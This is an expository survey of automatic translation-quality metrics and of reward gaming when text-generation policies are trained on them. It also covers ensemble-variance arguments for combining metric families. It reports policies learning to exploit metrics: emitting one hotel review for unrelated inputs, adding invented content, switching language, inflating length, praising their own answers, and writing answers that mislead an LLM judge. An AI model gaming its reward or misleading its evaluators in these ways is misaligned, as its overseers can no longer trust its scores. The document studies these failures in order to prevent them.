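# Combining different kinds of quality metrics to reduce reward gaming in text generation

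## What are the metric families, and what does gaming them mean?

An automatic quality metric is a program that gives generated text a numerical score meant to track its quality. Researchers in machine translation have built such metrics for more than twenty years because human grading is slow and expensive. Developers now also use the scores as rewards when they train a text-generating model, called the policy, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. But a score that tracks quality well on ordinary translations may track it badly on translations that a policy has learned to produce because they score well. When the score rises but the quality does not, researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to build the reward from several metrics that work in different ways, in the hope that a policy cannot exploit them all at once.

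### Four ways to score a translation

A metric family is a group of metrics that judge text in the same way from the same inputs. The oldest family is lexical: it compares the words or characters of an output with those of a reference, a translation that a human has made of the same source. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed counting how many of the output's word sequences also occur in the reference, for sequences of one to four words. With p₁ to p₄ as the four fractions of matching sequences, c as the length of the output and r as the length of the reference,

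BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

If the reference is "The cat is on the mat" and the output is "The cat is on a mat", five of the six words match, as do three of the five pairs, two of the four triples and one of the three four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1 and the score is (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4), or about 0.54. The output "The cat is on the hat" is wrong but scores 0.76, because its one wrong word comes at the end and breaks fewer sequences. "There is a cat on the mat", which Papineni and colleagues use as a second reference in one of their examples, scores zero against the first because the two share no four-word sequence. BLEU's designers accepted such flaws in individual scores because they meant the metric for averages over a whole test corpus, but a policy in training usually gets its reward one output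 at a time.

BLEU also guards against degenerate outputs. Every word in the output "the the the the the the the" appears in the reference, so the fraction of matching words would be 7/7. BLEU credits each word only as often as a reference contains it, which lowers the fraction to 2/7. The factor BP penalizes outputs that are too short. The two-word output "of the" matches perfectly against a 16-word reference, but BP cuts its score to less than a thousandth of what it would otherwise be.

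Maja Popović's chrF (2015) compares characters instead of words, so a correct stem with a wrong ending gets partial credit. Precision P is the share of the output's character sequences found in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences found in the output. chrF averages each over sequence lengths one to six, then usually combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which weights recall more heavily. ROUGE, the standard lexical metric in summarization, also counts overlap with a reference.

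Neural metrics replace counting with a trained model. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) passes the source, the output and the reference separately through a language model pretrained on many languages, which turns them into vectors s, h and r, respectively. A small network takes h, r, the position-by-position products of h with s and with r, and the absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r|, and outputs one number, which training brings close to human ratings. A synonym need not lower the score, since COMET compares vectors rather than spellings. On English–German data from 2019, the best of three COMET versions reached a correlation of 0.427 with human preferences between pairs of translations, against 0.248 for BLEU. COMET still relies mostly on the reference, and Rei and colleagues left the raw source vector out of the network's input because it added almost nothing.

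Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) joined the source and the translation into a single input, so that the model could relate the words of one directly to the words of the other. They trained it first on 657,000 rated translations that came with references, then on further ratings without them. For one track of a 2022 competition, they averaged six such models, which raised the mean correlation with human scores from 0.644 for the best single model to 0.666. An average of similar models is called a homogeneous ensemble. The gain was in accuracy on ordinary translations, and it does not show how accurate the average would remain on the output of a policy that optimizes it.

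An LLM judge is a general language model that receives the source, the output and written grading instructions. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!". (WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where teams compete on shared data.) A scorer might give this translation 25 percent or mark the words that are wrong.

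The most trusted human evaluation, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), also works by marking the wrong words. Professional translators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds one point and a major error five (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025, *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*), so lower totals are better. A translator who marked "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one would arrive at 6. Much of the data used to train metrics is cruder and comes from direct assessment, in which mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. In error span annotation, a newer protocol, expert raters mark the errors and then give an overall score, also from 0 to 100.

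Judges no longer need to be very large. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompt open models of under 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of MQM errors, suggested corrections and a full revised translation in a single pass. They report higher system-level agreement with humans than traditional neural metrics achieve. The organizers of the 2026 evaluation task subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Smaller judges matter for training because a reward has to score a great many outputs, and the cost of running judges had been a drawback.

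| Family | Example | What it reads | Training data | Errors that can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | BLEU, chrF | Output, reference | None | Any departure from the reference's wording, harmless or not |
| Neural reference-based | COMET | Source, output, reference | Human ratings of translations | Meaning that differs from the reference; clumsy wording, as far as raters penalized it |
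| Quality estimation | CometKiwi | Source, output | Human ratings, with references only in the first stage | Content mistranslated, missing or added relative to the source; clumsy wording |
| LLM judge | GPT-4.1 with a grading prompt | Source, output, instructions; sometimes a reference | General text; for some judges also MQM annotations | Whatever the instructions cover and the model knows enough to notice, including style and wrong language |

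The rows overlap. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, a general language model, by adding a final layer that outputs a number instead of text, and the same trained model can score with or without a reference. The twelve general-purpose LLM judges that Lavie and colleagues ran at WMT25 all worked without references, so by their inputs they count as quality estimation. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, the versions most people use, read different inputs but were trained on the same ratings. A reward can therefore contain fewer independent measurements than metrics.

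Still, the families behave differently. Over the 14 language pairs with references at WMT25, GPT-4.1 agreed best with humans about which translation systems were better, scoring 0.849 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, followed by chrF at 0.789, COMET-22 at 0.709 and CometKiwi-22 at 0.526. The order changed on individual segments, which are closer to what a reward has to rank. There, chrF scored 0.554, COMET-22 0.539, GPT-4.1 0.489 and CometKiwi-22 0.484. Lavie and colleagues did not expect the lexical metrics to do so well, and suggest the unusually long and difficult texts as a possible cause.

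They also compared language pairs that had good human references with pairs that had poor ones. On the pairs with poor references, system-level agreement was 0.152 lower for chrF and only 0.043 lower for COMET-22, but 0.178 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small reference-free judge. This is what one would expect if each family's mistakes come from its inputs. But the comparison is rough, because the pairs with poor references involve Russian, Chinese and German, which language models know well, and this alone could have raised the judge's agreement.

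### How a score becomes pressure on a model

The simplest way to use a metric is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n candidates, the metric scores each one, and the user keeps the one with the best score. This doesn't change the model's weights. In translation, the metric is often a QE model, because a text that still needs translating has no reference, and the procedure is then called QE reranking.

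Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR decoding, gets round the missing reference in another way. It treats the other candidates as stand-in references and picks the candidate h that has the highest average score against them:

choose the h that maximizes (1/n) × Σⱼ metric(h, yⱼ), where y₁ to yₙ are the sampled candidates.

The method rejects a candidate that resembles none of the others, even if it is the best translation. It can use a reference-based metric such as COMET to choose among n candidates, but this takes roughly n² comparisons, while reranking takes n scores.

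Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. A common recipe is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a group of outputs for the same source, the metric gives each a reward r, and training raises or lowers the probability of each output in line with its advantage:

advantage of output i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

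Suppose four translations score 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.90. The mean is 0.84 and the standard deviation about 0.037, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If the scores were ten times closer together, at 0.836, 0.838, 0.840 and 0.846, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation is convenient because it makes training insensitive to the metric's scale. But when four translations are equally good and the metric separates them only by some quirk, training reinforces that quirk as strongly as it would a real difference in quality.

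Reranking can only choose among outputs the model already produces. Reinforcement learning optimizes the metric over thousands of steps and can train the policy to produce outputs that the original model would almost never have written and that have no examples in the metric's training data.

### Gaming and overoptimization

Reward gaming is a rise in the measured score without a matching rise in real quality. It includes cases where a policy's score rises while human ratings stay flat, though these are less harmful than cases where ratings fall. Overoptimization means continuing to optimize past the point where real quality peaks.

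The standard picture of it comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They could not afford human ratings at every step of every run, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled data, smaller proxy models learned from the labels, and policies then optimized the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, flattened, and then fell. For best-of-n the curve had a simple form. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, a measure of how far the outputs have moved. The gain in gold score was then close to

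d × (α − βd),

where α stands for how much of the early gain is real and β for how fast it turns bad. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at d = α/β, so the way from the best policy back to no improvement is as long as the way up. For reinforcement learning the fitted form was d × (α − β log d). Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, gave better curves. The weak point of the design is that "real quality" was another model's opinion, and a gold model and a proxy of similar build may share faults that a human would catch.

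There are signs of the same effect in translation outside controlled experiments. Some teams at WMT25 had tuned their systems on automatic metrics. Lavie and colleagues recomputed each metric's agreement with humans after leaving out every system that might have been tuned this way. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while agreement hardly changed for chrF and GPT-4.1, which were less likely to have been used for tuning. The largest gain, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a control metric that scores the output without using the source or reference. The tuned systems may have learned to write text that scores well on trained metrics whatever the source contains. But the figures cannot prove this, because the remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, which differ from the others in more than their tuning.

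### Two literatures on one problem

Most work on reward gaming comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants. RLHF scores text with reward models, which are trained on human choices between pairs of answers. Reward models and translation metrics both take in text and output a number that should match human judgment, but research on the two developed separately. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) sampled up to 300 papers per field and year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations from one field to the other made up less than 10 percent of the total. Nearly 40 percent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models.

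He then tried each field's tools on the other's tests. One benchmark for reward models includes hard translation pairs, where the scorer must pick the version that humans preferred. From English to Chinese, the three-year-old CometKiwi, with 550 million parameters, was right 86 percent of the time and GPT-4o 80 percent. From English to German, CometKiwi scored 68 percent to GPT-4o's 61, just behind the open model Aya Expanse. Into English, it scored only 59 percent, against GPT-4o's 77 from Chinese and 71 from German. The small metric's advantage therefore depends on the direction of translation, and neither kind of scorer could simply replace the other.

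The reverse test used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgments of summaries, to measure how well metrics judge whether the source article supports a summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human answers, and the best prompted language model reached 0.50. More relevant here, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two judges from different companies, gave the same verdict on 89 percent of items, while human raters agree with each other on 73 percent. The language models in the test matched the human labels on about 70 to 74 percent of items. If their errors were independent, two judges with that accuracy would agree only about 60 percent of the time. Faulty human labels must explain some of the extra agreement, since they make both judges count as wrong together, but probably not all of it, so a second judge of the same kind may add little to the first.

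Translation researchers already combine different scorers when they evaluate systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used several trained metrics alongside LLM judges. It cautions that the trained metrics correlate highly with one another and that developers may already have optimized their systems against the judges. Both problems are worse when the mixture is used as a reward, because the policy has thousands of training steps to find any flaws the components share.

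The question is whether a heterogeneous ensemble, a reward that combines metrics from different families, is harder to game than a single metric or a homogeneous ensemble. A fair test would optimize the same policy by the same amount against each of the three rewards, then evaluate the results with a measure that is not part of any of them, preferably errors marked by professional translators.

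## How does a single metric fail when a model is trained on it?

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, found that nonsense can score very well on some reference-based metrics, even though these metrics compare each output with a correct translation. They took ordinary translation models for English paired with German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions, and trained each one further on one of six metrics. Two of these, BLEU and BERTScore, match the words of the output to those of the reference, but BERTScore compares the words' vectors in a pretrained language model, so synonyms can match. BARTScore uses the probability that a pretrained text generator assigns to a text. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are neural metrics trained on human ratings.

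The method was minimum risk training. For each source sentence the model proposes 12 candidates, and training lowers

risk = Σ P(candidate) × loss(candidate),

where P is the model's probability for a candidate and the loss is larger when the metric's score is worse. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and losses 0.4 and 0.2. The risk is 0.34. Swapping the probabilities would cut it to 0.26, so training shifts probability towards the second candidate, whether or not it is the better translation.

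### BLEURT and the hotel review

Yan and colleagues stopped each run where the metric it was trained on peaked and measured how much the other metrics had changed. The table gives the changes for English–German in percent. A fall of more than 100 percent means a positive score turned negative.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
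| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE | −31.7 | −11.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |
| BLEURT | −100.0 | −107.5 | +15.0 | −435.0 | −423.1 |
| BARTScore | −100.0 | −176.8 | −79.8 | −574.4 | −397.1 |

(Training on BLEU changed nothing, because the starting models were already the ones with the best BLEU scores.)

The model trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. It turned 689 of the 3,003 English test sentences into the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the staff and contains a word that doesn't exist, and another 386 into a copy that differs by one capital letter. Together, these outputs cover 36 percent of the test set. BLEURT gives this review 0.87 when the reference is "123", 0.90 when it is "a", and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you". Yan and colleagues call a text that scores high against unrelated references a universal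 adversarial translation. BARTScore had them too, and a German–English model trained on it output the word "Mallorca!" over and over for many sentences.

They propose a different cause for each metric. The German–English training corpus contains many hotel reviews, so a translation model can easily produce one. BLEURT's own training data came partly from translation corpora, along with a large amount of synthetic data, and they suspect this made it score similar text too highly. BARTScore's weakness seems to come from its design. A metric that rewards probable text will reward whatever a text generator can easily produce, including repetition. When they tried a variant that measures how probable the reference is given the output, the model learned suffixes it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

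Training on BLEURT failed in only some translation directions. Into English, its score peaked within 100 to 550 steps, and most other metrics held steady or rose. Out of English, it kept climbing for 1,400 to 5,750 steps, whereas COMET peaked within 800 steps in all six directions. During those longer BLEURT runs, BLEU fell by 97 percent for Chinese and 51 percent for Finnish, so a score that keeps rising long after others have levelled off is a warning sign.

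The milder cases in the table are harder to interpret. Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15 percent, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the model had moved towards good paraphrases, which BLEU penalizes. They may be right, but they collected no human ratings, so the drop could also come from an early stage of reward gaming.

They also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tend to move together during training. COMET and UniTE are both built on XLM-RoBERTa, and BLEURT and BERTScore on BERT. These two pairs had the strongest correlations for translation into English. For translation out of English, where BLEURT failed, its correlation with BERTScore was still 0.82. Yet BERTScore collapsed when the English–German model learned to produce the hotel review. Two metrics' scores can therefore correlate on most text but differ sharply on the one output that a policy has learned to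 exploit.

This suggests combining metrics, which Yan and colleagues tried for English–German translation by training on BLEURT with BERTScore in one run and BLEURT with COMET in another. The hotel reviews disappeared. The entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model repeats itself, was 6.58 bits for BLEURT alone, about what a model would get by choosing evenly among 96 sentences. With either mixture it was 11.55 bits, the same as for the human references and the highest value possible for 3,003 sentences. The mixture of BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 percent, slightly more than training on COMET alone, without the loss in BLEU.

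Adding the ordinary token-level training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference, also worked. When this loss made up 40 to 60 percent of the total, BLEU and BERTScore stayed level and the trained metrics rose. Stopping the BLEURT run before the collapse gave larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

These results are encouraging for mixed rewards, but limited. They cover only one language direction, and entropy detects only repetition, so a model that mistranslated every sentence in a different way would also score 11.55. For the remedy to work, the second metric only had to score the hotel review badly. It didn't have to be very different from the first. BLEURT and COMET belong to the same family, and BLEURT and BERTScore share a pretrained model.

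### A quality estimator as the reward

Quality estimation is an attractive reward because it needs no reference translations, so a developer can train on any text in the source language. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with COMET-QE, a reference-free relative of COMET. In each round, the policy generated eight translations of each sentence and was trained on the one COMET-QE scored highest. The experiments ran for 10 or 20 rounds with LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB, a translation system for 200 languages. Each model was trained on four translation directions at once.

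In three of the four combinations of model and language group, BLEURT, which was used only for checking, fell at some point while the reward rose. One Chinese–English example, a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, shows why. COMET-QE gave the correct translation 2.84, but it gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, and 4.58 to a translation into German. Such outputs were rare at first, but whenever one scored highest, it became training data and made the next one more likely. Error rates therefore stayed low through the early and middle rounds and then surged.

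The worst case was NLLB on Ukrainian, Czech and English, where the average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. For Ukrainian to Czech it fell from 61.5 to 29.7, while English to Ukrainian improved slightly. The average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, although many of the outputs were in the wrong language. A developer who trained on COMET-QE and checked the result with COMET would therefore have reported a success. He et al. suspect that the two metrics are similar enough to share the weakness, and point out that most open metrics are trained on the same human ratings.

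They added two rules to fix this. A translation could not be chosen if it was far too long or too short for its source, or if a language detector found the wrong language. With the rules, the same NLLB model reached 65.9 on BLEURT instead of 41.4. The rules made little difference where the plain reward had not caused trouble. LLaMA on the same languages gained 11.0 points without them and 10.9 with them. Professional translators compared LLaMA's output before and after training with the rules, and judged the later output at least as good in 92.5 percent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 percent from Chinese to English. Those figures include ties and come from a setting that had not collapsed under the plain reward.

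Such rules only catch errors that somebody has already noticed and can detect easily. They miss fluent content that the source does not support, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and language detectors are unreliable for very small languages. With a second metric, nobody needs to know beforehand what the failure will look like.

### When training on one metric works

Training on a single metric does not always lead to gaming. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) trained English-to-German and English-to-French models on BLEU, COMET or COMET-QE, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They report that the neural rewards improved scores on all types of metric. On the larger English–French dataset, training on COMET-QE raised BLEU from 35.6 to 36.3 and COMET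 from 80.5 to 82.4. On a smaller one, BLEU rose from 41.5 to 44.6.

The claim is a little too strong. BLEURT, the one neural metric in their evaluation from outside the COMET line, stayed level or fell by up to half a point on each of the four datasets when they trained on COMET or COMET-QE. There were no human ratings to check this against. Still, no score collapsed, and the gains in BLEU are hard to explain as gaming of COMET-QE, which doesn't use a reference.

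Ramos and colleagues stress data filtering, but it can't fully explain why these runs held up. Using COMET-QE to select the best 300,000 to 500,000 sentence pairs from the two large datasets improved the results, but their models did not collapse on unfiltered data either. They also generated translations with beam search, which keeps to outputs to which the model already assigns high probability, whereas He and colleagues sampled more freely. Beam search probably helps, but it can't be sufficient, since Yan and colleagues used it too and still got hotel reviews.

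The amount of optimization is a more plausible explanation. On English–French, PPO raised the COMET-QE score only from 13.5 to 17.7. When Ramos and colleagues had the untuned model write 100 candidates and picked the one with the highest COMET-QE score, the score reached 39.1, but BLEU fell from 35.6 to 30.0 and BLEURT from 68.1 to 66.2. Optimizing the same metric therefore did harm only when the optimization was heavy, which fits the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Reinforcement learning also isn't always the method that optimizes a metric hardest. The number of languages a model can write may also matter. Each of Ramos and colleagues' models had one target language, while NLLB could write 200 and could easily drift into the wrong one.

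### LLM judges as rewards

Recent work has moved to LLM judges, mostly for question answering and general writing rather than translation. The judge is often given a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on such scores from GPT-4o-mini and had three stronger judges from different companies regrade the answers. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

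But the better judge did not make the answers better overall. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 86 percent of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78 percent when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less correct, and almost three points less concise on a seven-point scale. The training judge had applied the rubrics fairly well, but the rubrics were incomplete. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to things it should avoid.

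Training amplifies length bias more visibly than any other. In *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers about 30 percent longer than models trained partly on fixed rules. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy that learned long, repetitive and overly polite replies from a small judge. Adding a reward for suitable length only led the policy to game the reward in other ways. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this shift in a controlled experiment with a reward model. A length penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change.

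In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied style biases by deliberately adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, a particular format, or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the score without it stalled or fell. On a test of instruction following, a model trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while one trained without any bonus scored 33.3. The policy exploited the rewarded words from about step 116 but self-praise only from step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to how often each feature accompanied good answers early in training, which would mean that a policy first exploits the biases most closely associated with quality. Their bonus was large and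 clear-cut, however, and a policy may be slower to exploit a natural bias.

Self-praise also arises when no one has deliberately introduced it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly asserted that its answer met the rubric, even when the requested explanation was missing. When a judge that had to quote evidence for each criterion regraded the answers, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

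A judge may also favour text from its own model or a closely related one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares judges with human labels and with unrelated judges, and finds this preference in most of the pairs it covers. Researchers dispute how much of it is real bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes roughly 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can inflate the rewards of a policy that writes in the style of the reward model's own base model. The concern is reasonable, but the evidence that training amplifies this bias is much weaker than the evidence on length.

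Letting the judge reason before it scores does not reliably prevent reward gaming. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a large one, then used the small judges to train policies. When the small judges did not reason, the policy's reward rose while the large judge's score fell. When they did reason, both rose, but one policy achieved this by writing answers that misled the large judge. Those answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training.

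### Where the failures come from

Some of these failures occur because the metric lacks necessary information. COMET-QE receives only a source and an output, neither of which specifies the language the user wanted. The German version of the whisky heading is a good translation for someone who reads German. A judge has a similar problem if its rubric doesn't specify that length or invented facts should count against an answer. Supplying the missing information does not always help. COMET receives a reference in the right language but still missed the wrong-language outputs, probably because its underlying model gives similar vectors to sentences that mean the same thing in different languages.

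BLEURT did have a reference for the hotel review, and "123" has nothing to do with hotels. If Yan and colleagues are right, the fault lies in BLEURT's training data. Much of reward models' preference for length and lists also comes from their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset behind several popular reward models. When only one of two answers was formatted as a list, the human raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They found that a reward model had exaggerated the modest tendency in its data. On these pairs, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

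Other failures follow from how a metric computes its score, and better data would not remove them. BARTScore rewards repetition because repeated text is probable. ROUGE counts shared words but does not measure whether they form readable sentences, so training on it has produced nearly unreadable summaries. An LLM judge processes the whole output, including any claims the output makes about its own quality, so those claims can influence its score. In chrF, such claims only add characters that don't match the reference.

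The source of a failure therefore affects which second metric would help. A reference-based metric can make up for what quality estimation lacks, provided that it actually uses the reference to check the language. If the failure comes from training data, the second metric should be trained on different data or not trained at all, which rules out many obvious choices because so many neural metrics are trained on the same ratings. If the failure comes from how the score is computed, even a crude lexical metric may help, since neither "Mallorca!" nor a paragraph of self-praise overlaps much with a reference.

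## Why would different kinds of errors cancel, and when do they not?

Yan and colleagues eliminated the hotel reviews that BLEURT overrated by adding a second metric that gave them low scores. More generally, if one metric overrates an output and the others don't, averaging their scores reduces the inflation. Averaging helps less when the metrics often make the same mistakes.

### The variance of an average

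Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each score as a sum:

score from scorer j = true quality + offset of scorer j + error of scorer j.

The offset is the same for every candidate translation of one source. For example, a metric that underrates all translations of legal texts has a negative offset on those texts. Offsets cannot change which candidate scores highest, and GRPO removes them by subtracting the group's mean reward. The error varies from candidate to candidate and averages zero over the outputs the model ordinarily produces. All scores must be on a common scale before averaging, or the scorer with the widest range will dominate.

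Now take the mean of J scorers. Suppose each scorer's error has variance s², and let r be the average correlation between the errors of two scorers. The error of the mean is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is 1/J² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are J variances of s² each and J(J − 1) covariances that average rs²:

variance of the mean's error = (1/J²) × (Js² + J(J − 1)rs²) = s²(1/J + r(J − 1)/J).

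With uncorrelated errors the variance falls to s²/J, and with perfectly correlated errors it stays at s². Dividing s² by this variance gives the effective number of scorers,

J / (1 + (J − 1)r),

which is how many uncorrelated scorers would do equally well. For four scorers with s² = 1 and r = 0.75, the variance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.81, and the effective number is about 1.2. With r = 0.1 the variance is 0.325 and the effective number about 3.1.

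Adding more scorers of the same kind soon stops helping. As J grows, the variance approaches rs² and the effective number of scorers approaches 1/r. At r = 0.75, even a thousand scorers are equivalent to only 1.33 independent ones, with a variance of 0.75s². Two scorers with r = 0.1 do better, with a variance of 0.55s², which is the simplest form of the statistical argument for a heterogeneous ensemble.

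An ensemble may have several scorers from each family. Suppose two scorers come from one family and two from another, with a correlation of 0.75 within each family and 0.1 across them. Two of the six pairs are within a family, so the average correlation is 0.32, the variance is 0.49 and the effective number is about 2. Adding the second scorer from each family lowers the variance only from 0.55 to 0.49.

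If each scorer's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part uⱼ, and all these parts are independent, then the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The correlation r is the fraction of a single scorer's error variance that comes from c. Averaging shrinks the individual parts but not the shared one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to LLM judges and found that nine judges provided only two effective votes.

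Only the correlation between two metrics' errors, r, matters here, and it is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Two excellent metrics have highly correlated scores because both follow quality, which is no reason to drop either of them. Measuring r requires some knowledge of the true quality.

### What a search can exploit

The variance describes the error on a typical output, but an optimizer looks for the output with the highest score. Such an output is likely to be better than average and also likely to be overrated. Afrin and Shihab ask by how much the mean score of the best-scoring of K candidates exceeds its true quality. With the offset set to zero, the expected overstatement is at most

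√(2v ln K),

where v limits how often large errors occur. For Gaussian errors v equals the variance of the mean's error.

The proof is short. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error M among the K candidates, so it is enough to bound the expected value of M. For any positive number λ, e^(λM) is at most the sum of e^(λz) over the K errors z. The assumption about large errors is that each of these terms has an expected value of at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms, with the help of Jensen's inequality, gives

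expected M ≤ (ln K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v ln K).

| Reward | Variance of error | Bound on overstatement, K = 32 | Expected overstatement | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Four scorers, r = 0.75 | 0.81 | 2.37 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Four scorers, r = 0.1 | 0.325 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 1.80 |

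The last two columns need the further assumption that true quality is also Gaussian, with variance 1, and independent of the errors. A perfect scorer would then find a candidate with an expected quality of 2.07. The bound is loose because the winner is seldom the candidate with the largest error. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of this Gaussian model with 120 combinations of J, r and K, the overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also proves that the expected maximum of K standard Gaussian draws approaches √(2 ln K) as K grows, so the bound on M itself becomes tight.

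Because the logarithm grows slowly, a modest cut in variance allows a search over many more candidates at the same bound. With one scorer, the bound reaches 2.63 at 32 candidates. With four scorers, it reaches 2.63 at about 71 candidates if r = 0.75, and at about 43,000 if r = 0.1.

These figures hold for reranking, where the candidates come from a fixed distribution. The candidates do not have to be independent, and the search may even react to earlier scores, as long as the errors of each new candidate still average zero and have thin tails given everything that came before. Afrin and Shihab point out that repeated policy training can break this condition because it moves the policy towards regions where the scorers are wrong. The bound is therefore only an analogy for reinforcement learning.

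How rare large errors are also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits a reward into true utility and an error. If the error is independent of utility and has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, then selecting for higher reward keeps raising utility. If the error has heavy tails, selection can raise the reward without limit while utility ends up no better than at the start, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from very large errors.

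In the Gaussian model, the winner's quality keeps rising with K however noisy the scorers are, so the model cannot reproduce the fall in gold score that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Nor can it reproduce more extreme failures, such as a policy that answers everything with a hotel review. Averaging also protects less against rare, very large errors. If one of four scorers overrates an output by 20 points, the mean still rises by 5 points, which is five standard deviations if true quality has a standard deviation of 1.

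Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found score distributions mostly close to Gaussian, which suggests light-tailed errors. But they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice. A bounded metric such as BLEURT can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, yet the hotel review caused much the same problem.

### The cost of a weak metric

Real metrics differ in accuracy, and a diverse ensemble may have to include a poor one. For squared error there is an exact identity:

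squared error of the mean = average squared error of the scorers − average squared distance of the scorers from their mean.

Suppose two metrics give 0.9 and 0.5 to a translation whose true quality is 0.6. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. Each score lies 0.2 from their mean of 0.7, so their average squared distance from the mean is 0.04. Subtracting this from 0.05 gives 0.01, the squared error of the mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of decomposition to many other measures of error. The identity guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the metrics' average squared error, but it can be larger than the best metric's. In this example, the second metric alone would have done as well as the mean.

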